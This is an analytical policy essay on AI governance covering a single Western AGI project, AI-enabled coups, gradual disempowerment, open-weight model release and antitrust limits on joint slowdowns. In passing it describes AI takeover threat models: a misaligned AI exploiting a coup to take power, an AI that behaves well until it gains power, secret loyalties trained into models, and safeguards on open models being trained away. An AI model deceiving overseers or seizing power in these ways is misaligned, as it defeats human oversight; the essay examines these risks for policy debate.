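*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines a less ambitious plan in which the United States and its allies merge their efforts to build AGI. Forethought expects a merger to reduce racing between Western companies, but doubts it would do so by much. Teams inside a single project could still race one another, and regulation could slow companies without merging them. Competing companies also have reasons to expose one another's faults, publish safety research and build safer products, at least where customers can tell the difference.

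The effect on the American lead over China is harder to predict. Pooling Western chips might speed up the American project and lengthen that lead, which could make development safer because a country that is 12 months ahead can stop for most of a year at the most dangerous stage and still finish first. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Bureaucracy might also slow the American project. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to order a pause.

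The effect of concentration on the risk of model theft is similarly uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to secure and better government protection. But it would be a more valuable target, and spies might attack before its defences were ready. A very large project could have more weak points than several small ones, since it would employ more people in more buildings. Forethought concludes that a merger would more reliably keep models from terrorists and minor states than from China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying.

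Forethought is very unsure, but its best guess is that merging Western AGI projects into one would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Forethought also rejects the common claim that such a merger is inevitable. Rising training costs favour fewer projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, the market can support at least two.

### How a small group could seize power

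People who want to overthrow a government have needed help from soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom might refuse or warn the public. Sufficiently capable AI could do much of their work instead. Forethought thinks concentrating AI development in a single project would make a coup easier, partly because no other Western developer would have systems strong enough to resist one. The project would also have no commercial reason to release its best models, so its leaders could keep the strongest capabilities to themselves.

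Another danger is a secret loyalty, in which someone trains an AI to serve a particular person while appearing to serve everyone. Engineers at a rival company might recognise the signs, but with a single project, there would be few qualified outsiders to look for them. Ordinary mistakes would also get less scrutiny. Because a president has limited time, the government could work much more closely with one project than with five, which would bring AI and state power closer together.

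Careful design could reduce these dangers. Forethought suggests limiting a central project to safety tests and the first, most expensive stage of training. Many private companies could then adapt its models and compete to sell them. The law could also stop the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But Forethought has seen no plan that seems strong enough, and asks what would make a project obey such rules once it became very powerful. A strong competitor would remain an obstacle even if the project's leaders managed to repeal the legal limits.

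Anthropic's Dario Amodei shares some of this concern. In a January 2026 essay, he ranked AI companies as the next danger after authoritarian governments, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. He pointed out that they own huge data centres, understand the technology best and could use their products to manipulate millions of users. A month later, he told an interviewer that there was "a certain randomness" to who ends up leading these companies, as Angelo reported. A government project wouldn't necessarily reassure him either, since his main demand, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, is that democracies avoid any use of AI that would make them resemble the autocracies they oppose.

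People who think loss of control is the greater danger reply that nobody can seize power with an AI that doesn't obey. One participant in an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a coup would also give a misaligned AI its best opportunity to take power itself. The plotters would have to trust the AI with enormous power and couldn't easily have other people supervise it during the coup. If the AI then handed power to the plotters, that would at least be evidence that its developers had made it obedient.

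This argument makes loss of control more important, but it also gives people who fear it a reason to prevent coups. If a single project made a coup more likely, it would also make it more likely that someone would give a dangerous AI the means to take over. Amodei raised both concerns in a June 2026 essay, warning that serious risks from autonomous AI may follow soon after biological ones and naming the balance of power as one of five policy areas that need rethinking.

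### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose control of their future without a coup or a sudden AI takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Pay for work accounts for about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending for about 70%. If AI did most of the work, people would lose the wages that let them influence what companies produce. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

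Competition drives this process, because a company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that leaves them to faster and cheaper AI. The winners can then spend their profits persuading politicians and the public to allow more automation. This could happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. Generous public payments could keep people comfortable for a time, but people would still have less and less say in how resources were used. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and many people could no longer afford to live.

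Having many developers doesn't protect the public if all of them sell AI that replaces people. Merging the developers wouldn't remove the pressure to replace people, because the businesses that buy AI would still compete with one another. A single project could refuse to sell AI for certain jobs, such as judging criminal cases, without losing customers to a less scrupulous rival. But the public would then depend on the project's goodwill and have little power to insist on such limits.

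The process also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and Kasirzadeh's accumulative one, and observes that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. A long pause or a technical dead end would give people time to adapt their institutions.

### Restricting AI or preparing for it

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, reject restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers, a policy they call nonproliferation, because they think it creates a single point of failure. If thousands of products depend on the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit it in all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If someone leaks the model, a society that relied on keeping it secret has few other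 defences. Restriction also limits safety research, because only a few companies' employees can study the best models closely.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) recommends resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders more carefully, which would hinder terrorists whether or not they used AI. Governments could pay experts to find weaknesses in the computers of hospitals, schools and power grids. The internet offers a precedent, because programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders adopted them as standard tools.

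Kapoor and Narayanan compare keeping dangerous AI capabilities scarce with the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which required a treaty, decades of inspections and sometimes military force. That effort worked only partly, and it relied on enriched uranium being hard to obtain. They say AI has no such physical bottleneck. Rivals can match the best models within months, so a government that wanted to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would need ever stricter controls over research, products and perhaps the movement of scientists.

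Governments still have some control over who trains the next frontier model, because training one takes enormous numbers of chips and making the best chips depends on ASML's machines. They have much less control over abilities that AI already has, because better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost of copying them. Restrictions can therefore delay the spread of new abilities, but a country will gain little from the delay unless it uses the time to prepare.

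Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience requires many agencies and organisations to cooperate, which the US government does badly. Resilience also protects better against criminals and terrorists than against an AI that escapes human control. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organisations won't trust an AI with important decisions until it has proved reliable in minor ones, and that better AI will also help people detect deception. But people who fear loss of control worry about an AI that behaves well until it has enough power, and such an AI would pass those early trials.

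Both sides agree that some measures Narayanan and Kapoor favour, such as promoting competition through open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue those measures cautiously and be ready to change course. They see no such conflict in early-warning systems, whistleblower protection or more research on risks, which would help under either view.

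### A break-even calculation

The race models allow a rough comparison between losing control of AI and abusing it. In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two developers racing and 75% with three. He interprets this catastrophe as misalignment. Let q₂ and q₃ be the chance that someone uses AI to take power permanently if people do keep control of it, with two and three developers respectively. The chance of avoiding both disasters is 0.47(1 − q₂) with two developers and 0.25(1 − q₃) with three. Consolidation from three to two is therefore worse only if

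0.47(1 − q₂) < 0.25(1 − q₃).

If three developers would never abuse their power, q₃ is 0, and q₂ must exceed 1 − 0.25/0.47, or about 47%, for consolidation to do more harm than good. If q₃ is 10%, q₂ must exceed about 52%. These thresholds are high because a merger in this scenario nearly doubles the chance that people keep control of AI, and only a large risk of tyranny would cancel that benefit.

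The threshold falls sharply if loss of control is less likely. Gan also considers a 25% chance with three developers but gives no matching figure for two. For illustration, suppose that consolidation always cuts cumulative hazard by the same proportion as in his main scenario, about 46%. With q₃ at 0, the results are:

| Chance of losing control, three developers | Chance of losing control, two developers | Consolidation is worse if q₂ is above |
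|---|---|---|
| 75% | 53% | 47% |
| 25% | 14.5% | 12% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 5% |
| 5% | 2.8% | 2% |

Only the first row uses Gan's own figures for both cases. The last two rows are below the range in which his model works, so they only illustrate the arithmetic. If few losses of control would have happened anyway, merging developers can't prevent many, and a small increase in the danger of tyranny is enough to outweigh the benefit.

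This may explain much of the disagreement. Forethought puts the chance of doom from misalignment below 10%, which corresponds to a threshold of about 5% or less. Someone who puts that chance at 75% could agree fully with Forethought about coups and still support the merger.

The calculation treats the two disasters as equally bad and leaves out foreign developers and terrorists. If permanent tyranny were half as bad as losing control of AI, the thresholds would double, to about 94% in the first row and 25% in the second. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to any such calculation, because there are no similar past events from which to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, and forecasters' guesses often differ by a factor of ten or more. That is a good reason not to approve or block a merger based on this table, but anyone who decides without numbers still has to judge which danger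 is greater.

### Why a common rule changes the comparison

Consolidation looks good in Gan's main scenario because it is compared with three developers racing at full speed. If the three followed a common rule, their chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%. Let q₍c₎ be the chance of a permanent seizure of power under that rule. The chance of avoiding both disasters is then 0.94(1 − q₍c₎). Even if two racing developers would never abuse their power, their chance of avoiding both is 0.47, which is better only if q₍c₎ is above 50%. With a weaker rule that delays AI by at most 12 months, the three developers' chance of catastrophe is 47%, and the threshold for q₍c₎ falls to about 11%.

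Once a common rule is in force, merging developers brings little further benefit. In Gan's main model, the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of developers, so merging them is worse overall if it makes a seizure of power even slightly more likely. If each developer instead adds its own danger, going from three to two at the same speed lowers the risk from about 6% to 4%, but a two-point increase in the chance of tyranny would cancel that reduction.

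A common rule creates a different risk of abuse, because its enforcer must be able to inspect data centres and stop training. A corrupt enforcer could punish some companies and spare others. But unlike a single project, an enforcer doesn't need to own the most powerful models or employ the people who build them, and separate companies could notice and publicise unequal treatment. The rule therefore seems less dangerous than a merger, provided governments can enforce it on everyone.

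### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

Forethought says it would be more favourable to a single project if it found that the government could protect one project from spies but not several, that China lacked the chips to speed up in response, or that regulation couldn't slow the race between Western companies. Its view would shift the same way if someone designed reliable safeguards against a coup, or if it came to think misaligned AI was much more dangerous than it does now.

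Supporters of concentration should change their minds if rivals regularly found dangerous faults that a developer's own staff had missed, because a merger would remove that check. Evidence that China had begun merging its projects in response to American plans would also count against a single Western project. So would a successful common rule, since it would show that governments can slow development without choosing a single developer.

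Narayanan and Kapoor's case would be weaker if new AI abilities kept helping attackers more than defenders even after governments had invested heavily in protection. It would also be weaker if an AI passed years of ordinary tests and then deliberately caused serious harm when someone gave it more power.

Researchers can investigate some of these questions without waiting for a disaster. For example, they could train a secret loyalty into a test model and ask two teams to find it, one from inside the company and one from outside. If insiders found the loyalty as often as outsiders did, a single project would have less need for rivals to expose such tampering. If both teams usually missed it, having separate companies would offer little protection against secret loyalties, though they could still resist a rival that tried to seize power.

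## Whether powerful models should be openly released

A developer that releases a model's weights (its trained parameters) lets anyone run and modify the model, but may keep its code and training data secret. A fully open-source release also includes the code and training data, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026).

Users of a closed model send their requests to computers the developer controls, so the developer can monitor users, ban some of them or withdraw the model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The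 controls lasted 18 days, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

Nobody could switch off an open-weight model in this way. Once people have copies, they can remove the safeguards, pass the copies on and run them where no one is watching. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, therefore calls the risk of misuse irreversible in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* But Anthropic's customers lost a tool overnight through no fault of their own, which is a good reason to want a model that nobody can take away.

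### Benefits for users and researchers

Open models are often much cheaper than closed ones. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open model. The saving was smaller with GLM-5.2, a stronger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which cost $6.12 compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6.

Users also gain control. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patients' records to an AI company, and the developer can't change or discontinue the hospital's copy. Several companies can also host the same open model and compete on price.

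Researchers can examine an open model's internal workings without asking the developer for permission, and AISI's staff do some of their safety research this way. Someone investigating a hiring program built on an open model could test the model for bias on thousands of invented applications. These tests wouldn't show how a particular employer had used the model, so a rejected applicant might still need a court order to get the employer's records.

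Open release also makes some present harms worse. Someone with an open image model can create fake sexual images of real people, including children, on a home computer, where no company can refuse the request, record it or close the user's account. Scammers can use open voice models to clone voices in the same way. The people who suffer these harms are mostly not the people who gain from cheaper AI, so concern for present harm doesn't automatically favour open release.

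### Misuse that nobody can monitor

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, an open model from August 2026, is a recent example. In April, Anthropic had given only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, its first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. By September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) had found that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind and that simple methods often defeated its safeguards. The Straits Times reported that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos (*Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*).

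Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but other testers also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. The Straits Times reports that in tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 long attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm has recorded for an open model. The model refused none of the offensive tasks. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical test, so the best closed models still seem well ahead on long attacks.

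Criminals and armies already use open models. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* cites an analysis by the think tank CSIS, which found that Russian military developers were adapting Chinese open models for use in Ukraine. The developers run the models on computers cut off from the internet, where no provider can detect or stop this use.

These cases are serious but far from existential. People who fear extinction worry more about what a developer might discover after release. If a model turns out to help with biological weapons or to deceive its users, the developer can withdraw it if it is closed but can only warn people if it is open.

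Open release also helps rivals catch up, because they can build on a finished model. According to Just Security, Chinese developers have narrowed the gap partly through distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. When they release these models openly, everyone gets abilities copied from closed American models, usually without the safeguards. A leader that loses its advantage within a few months has less time to pause for safety work.

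### How far open models trail closed ones

Testers measure the lag by giving open and closed models the same tasks, finding the closed model that performs about as well as the open one, and counting the months between their release dates. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones for specialists with ten years' experience. It also ran longer tests in simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

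Other testers measured different things. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports general ability and hacking separately. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cyber index from Epoch AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* cites a joint American and British assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

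| Open model | Ability tested | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields combined | about 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | just under 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | General ability | about 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | about 4 months | CAISI's parent agency, in The Straits Times |
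| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3 | Hacking | about 6 months | Council on Foreign Relations |

The lag depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by five months on short hacking tasks and by eight across five fields, and two groups' estimates for GLM-5.3 differ by two or three months. AISI's combined estimate of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, covers only hacking. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and it treats the long tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. All these figures count from the closed model's release, so open models are further behind the best unreleased models than the table shows.

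Chris Meserole gave a similar figure to a House subcommittee in June 2026, but for the gap between American and foreign models rather than between closed and open ones. He directs the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He said the gap used to be 12 to 18 months and has collapsed to "four to six months, something like that", according to the transcript by Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. He didn't explain how anyone had measured it, and his written testimony, Meserole (2026), *The AI Security Landscape*, doesn't include the figure.

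His account of a collapsing gap also fits poorly with an Epoch AI estimate, which Mahmood cited in congressional testimony, that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The evidence that the gap is now several months is much stronger than the evidence that it used to be over a year.

### American companies and Chinese models

Most of the strongest open models are Chinese. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of the tokens American customers sent through OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical of the market, and its figures exclude people who run downloaded models privately.

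The Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, spent seven months investigating this trend. They studied Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb uses models from the Chinese company Alibaba in customer support. Anysphere built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anysphere disclosed this only after releasing the model. A customer could therefore use a Chinese model without knowing it.

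In their report of 20 November (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), the chairs compare these models to Huawei's telephone equipment. American carriers bought it because it was cheap, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs say that Beijing is deliberately building dependence, that new licences already require some large users to negotiate separate terms, and that no one can safely assume Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. They also describe break-ins at several South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

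The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A company can keep running a downloaded model even if its developer goes bankrupt or Beijing bans further exports, so it risks losing only the next version. Uren also finds the chairs vague about security. Their warning that ordinary tests may miss problems in Chinese models applies to any AI system. DoorDash told the chairs that it treats its models' output and proposed actions as untrusted.

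The chairs recommend banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They also want an American alternative. In an earlier letter to DoorDash, they acknowledged that Chinese open models give companies an alternative to "a small number of proprietary model providers", according to the House Homeland Security Committee. A ban without an American replacement would leave those companies with the same few providers.

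Jack Cable, who runs a software security company, told the June hearing that the United States had no frontier open-weight models and that the government should fund some. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants American open-weight models to be safer than Chinese ones. American open models would reduce dependence on China, but criminals could remove their safeguards too, unless developers find protections that survive retraining.

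### If every developer published its findings

In Gan's model, openness slows the AI race as much as a common rule does, provided every developer publishes every capability finding at once. People usually expect openness to speed up AI development.

To see why, suppose that one of N developers does slightly more research. This adds the same amount to the industry's hazard whether findings are private or shared, and the developer counts only 1/N of the hazard it would count if everyone sped up. If findings are private, it alone arrives earlier and keeps the whole benefit. If they are shared, its extra effort is spread across all the developers, so it arrives earlier by only 1/N as much. Sharing therefore reduces the benefit by the same factor as the hazard, and the developer weighs danger against delay as the whole industry would.

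Let H′ be the hazard that extra research adds and τ the number of months it saves, when every developer does the same. Let V = H′/τ be the value of a month and r the monthly discount rate. If we ignore the prize for leadership, a developer with private findings stops speeding up when H′/N = rτ, which gives V = Nr. With shared findings, it stops when H′/N = rτ/N, which gives V = r, the same condition as under a common rule. Sharing also removes the prize as a reason to hurry, because all developers arrive at the same time.

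| Three developers | Hurdle for a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private findings, racing for the prize | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Private findings, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| All findings published at once | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

Gan gives three reasons why publication in practice would fall short of this ideal. First, developers could publish late, which would give each a head start until its findings appeared. In his model, a six-month lead over two otherwise equal rivals would raise a developer's chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 44%, restoring much of the incentive to race. Second, developers could keep some research private. Third, foreign rivals could read whatever American developers published, a possibility the model leaves out.

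The equations also use the developers' average research share, so three developers that pool their findings advance no faster than one working alone. In practice, pooling would avoid duplicated work and speed up progress, so developers would have to cut research further to keep to the same pace.

The result doesn't support today's open-weight releases, because releasing weights is different from publishing findings. Weights let a rival use and study a finished model, but they don't include the training methods, the failed experiments or the work on the next model. A developer could release last year's weights and keep secret everything it has learned since. Leading developers with closed models can now learn from open models without sharing their own findings, so they can still get ahead. Gan's model also leaves out attacks by people who download an AI.

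### Whether open weights disperse power

Amodei argues that open weights do little to disperse power because they "simply shift the concentration somewhat to those with the most compute and chips". He heads Anthropic, so he has an interest in the question, and he gives no figures. But the size of the newest models supports part of his argument. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. But GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which would fit in 160 gigabytes at the same precision, so many small companies could run it.

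Open weights let a small company run a powerful model, but a firm with 1,000 times as many chips can run roughly 1,000 times as many copies of it and train a better one. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and open weights don't change that. Open weights also might not stop a small group from seizing power with a secret model, because the public would have only weaker ones. If public models were six months behind, that lag would be a third of Gan's 18-month takeoff.

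Amodei's argument is much weaker when applied to everyday market power. A business using an open model can move to another host if its supplier raises prices or cuts it off, and it needs only enough computing power for its own work. Open weights therefore protect customers better than they protect the balance of power between governments, AI companies and the public. But they can also create dependence. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that widespread use of Chinese models gives the Communist Party leverage abroad, although having a copy of the model limits that leverage.

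### Delay, vetted access and capability thresholds

**Delayed release** gives defenders time to prepare. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and used the time to test and strengthen its safeguards. Two weeks gives software makers little time to fix their own products. Cable told the June hearing that only 6% of the 1,500 vulnerabilities Anthropic had disclosed using Mythos had been fixed. A delay of several months would help more, but only if software makers used it to fix vulnerabilities. A developer that waited alone could also lose customers to one that didn't.

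**Vetted access** lets selected users use a model while the developer keeps the weights. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before criminals had a comparable model. Restricted access also makes distillation harder, though Just Security points out that a rival needs access to only one of several similar models. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai's testing with vetted partners was brief, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic apply lasting registration rules to their models most capable of hacking.

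The drawback is that someone has to choose the users. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, warned at the hearing that companies the government favours might get the best security tools while others remained exposed. Small hospitals and water companies, which have the weakest defences, may also struggle to qualify. Vetted access therefore does less for competition and independent research than open release.

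**Capability thresholds** would allow open release of most models and restrict only the dangerous ones. Amodei supports government testing of open models as they approach the frontier. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) objects that only rich companies could afford such tests and that customers would end up with closed providers such as Anthropic. Testing only the strongest models would spare most small developers, but it would still limit competition among those models, where closed companies are most powerful.

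Another weakness of a threshold based on distance from the frontier is that a model that can break into hospital networks remains dangerous even after a closed company releases a better one. CNAS makes a similar point about Chinese AI and recommends judging what a system can do, not just how far behind it is. A fixed limit on dangerous abilities would follow that advice, and governments could raise it once defences had improved. Testers would have to allow for the possibility that users will make a model more dangerous by retraining it after release.

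An American threshold wouldn't stop anyone from downloading a Chinese model. It would be most useful for abilities that no open model yet has, such as giving serious help with biological weapons, because a developer can still keep those from spreading. For hacking abilities already publicly available in GLM-5.3, the resilience measures that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend would help more.

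## Whether rival developers may agree to slow down

A government can order every AI developer to slow down. Without such an order, developers could try to agree on a common pace, because one that slows down alone achieves little and may lose customers to rivals. But US competition law treats an agreement among rivals to hold back products as a serious offence, even if they mean well. In September 2026 the heads of four leading AI companies publicly backed a slower pace, and six days later some of their customers sued.

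Reducing present harms and reducing existential risk conflict more directly on this question than anywhere else in AI policy. A joint slowdown could give safety researchers the time they need, but Congress wrote antitrust law to stop that kind of agreement between competitors, because it usually leaves customers with fewer and worse products.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. It covers only agreements, so a developer that holds back its own model without consulting anyone doesn't break it, and neither does a rival that notices and independently does the same.

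Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds outright, or "per se", without considering the reasons for them. These include price fixing and output restrictions, in which competitors agree to limit what they develop, make or sell. Nicholas Felstead, an AI policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that a court could treat a coordinated pause as an output restriction, since rivals would be agreeing to stop building and releasing products.

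In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court said it ordinarily condemns output limits outright because they are so likely to harm competition. It made an exception for a college sports association's limits on televised football, weighing them under the rule of reason because teams can't run a league without agreeing on some things, but it still struck them down. AI developers would find it hard to claim the same exception, since they have sold models for years without agreeing on how fast to improve them.

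Even if a court didn't condemn the agreement outright, the developers would still have to persuade it that safety counts as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, so an industry can't justify restricting competition by arguing that it is too dangerous.

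Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers than to the engineers, because an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who aren't the developers' customers. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired an engineer, so the difference is smaller than it looks. The rule of reason weighs effects on competition, so a judge could accept that a pause would save lives and still find that this doesn't count in its favour.

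Losing an antitrust suit would be expensive, because successful private plaintiffs receive three times their losses. Suppose 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and an unlawful slowdown makes their subscriptions worth 10% less for six months. Each subscriber would lose $12, for a total of $120 million, and the companies would owe $360 million. State attorneys general can also sue, even if federal officials decide not to.

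### How legal risk rises with the scope of an agreement

**Sharing safety information** carries the least antitrust risk. A developer that discovers a new way to make chatbots write malware could warn its rivals without revealing its prices or plans. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Congress exempted such sharing from antitrust law in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers the 2014 statement a useful model for AI developers' reports of vulnerabilities, misuse and safety incidents, but notes that it doesn't settle whether developers may coordinate their pace or release dates.

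**Agreeing on common tests** is somewhat riskier. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint safety evaluation in 2025. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) notes that they tested only models already on the market, and suggests they may have feared scrutiny if they shared unreleased ones. The law firm Vinson & Elkins considers joint safety testing lawful under the rule of reason, according to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026). The risk grows if testers pass one developer's unreleased plans to another, or if large developers design a standard that smaller ones can't afford to meet.

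**Agreeing on speed or release dates** is the most dangerous. A common test can also lead to this kind of agreement if a failed result obliges developers to stop work. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme of this sort, which Felstead describes in five steps:

1. Testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers receive a warning and pause work on similar models.
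4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to reduce the risk.
5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds set in advance.

The legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit. If each decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement to challenge. If they sign a contract with each other, a court might condemn it outright. In an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead finds this version easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another's work, which looks like a joint restriction.

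Firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause more likely to hold. They would also help a plaintiff prove that the developers had an agreement and what its terms were. A vague understanding is safer in court, but any developer could abandon it and the others could not object.

OpenAI promises in its charter that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Felstead reasons that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but would presumably need the other project's consent to help. The two might then be agreeing to restrict output. The clause doesn't define what counts as a safety-conscious project or as close to AGI, so OpenAI may never have to act on it.

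These assessments suggest the following order of risk:

| What developers do | Example | Likely treatment under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone | One company delays its own model | No agreement, so little risk |
| Share safety information | Warnings about attacks, flaws and incidents | Low risk if they leave out prices and product plans |
| Set common tests | Joint red teaming, shared safety standards | Usually the rule of reason; riskier if the tests shut out smaller rivals |
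| Give one auditor power to trigger pauses | Separate contracts with the same auditor | Uncertain |
| Agree on speed or release dates | A joint cap on research or a joint delay | Highest risk; a court may condemn it outright |
| Obey a law that requires a pause | A legal duty to stop at a dangerous capability | Little risk, because obeying the law isn't a conspiracy |

### Protection short of an exemption

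Developers already have some legal protection for joint research. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures by the rule of reason and can limit damages to actual losses. In the example above, the companies would owe $120 million instead of $360 million. Felstead thinks well-drafted safety collaborations could qualify, because the Act covers experiments, prototype testing and exchanges of research information. But the Act expressly excludes agreements to restrict output, so it would not protect a joint pause.

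Companies could also once rely on the Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors, which described "safety zones" for joint projects that were unlikely to harm competition. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 because they considered them out of date. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

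On 23 February 2026 the two agencies opened a public inquiry into guidance on such collaborations. Several respondents asked them to protect safety work by AI developers. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, recommends restoring a safety zone for information sharing that the agencies had created for healthcare. It also recommends stronger protection for less sensitive data, such as aggregated, anonymous or old figures. That extra protection would suit market surveys better than safety warnings, since a warning that a model has escaped its test environment is of little use months later.

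The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, told the agencies that collaboration in AI can help competition. It recommended that they ask whether a project is likely to hurt consumers by restricting output, coordinating prices, excluding rivals or suppressing innovation. Shared research appears to pass this test, but a joint slowdown looks suspect.

A developer can describe a particular plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, which gives the department's view of how competition law applies. In September 2026, Stanley Woodward, who runs the department's antitrust division, said that anyone at a frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq, which adds that the department was reportedly considering new guidance. The need for guidance was still unsettled on 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of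 Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether existing law was enough or the agencies needed to clarify it.

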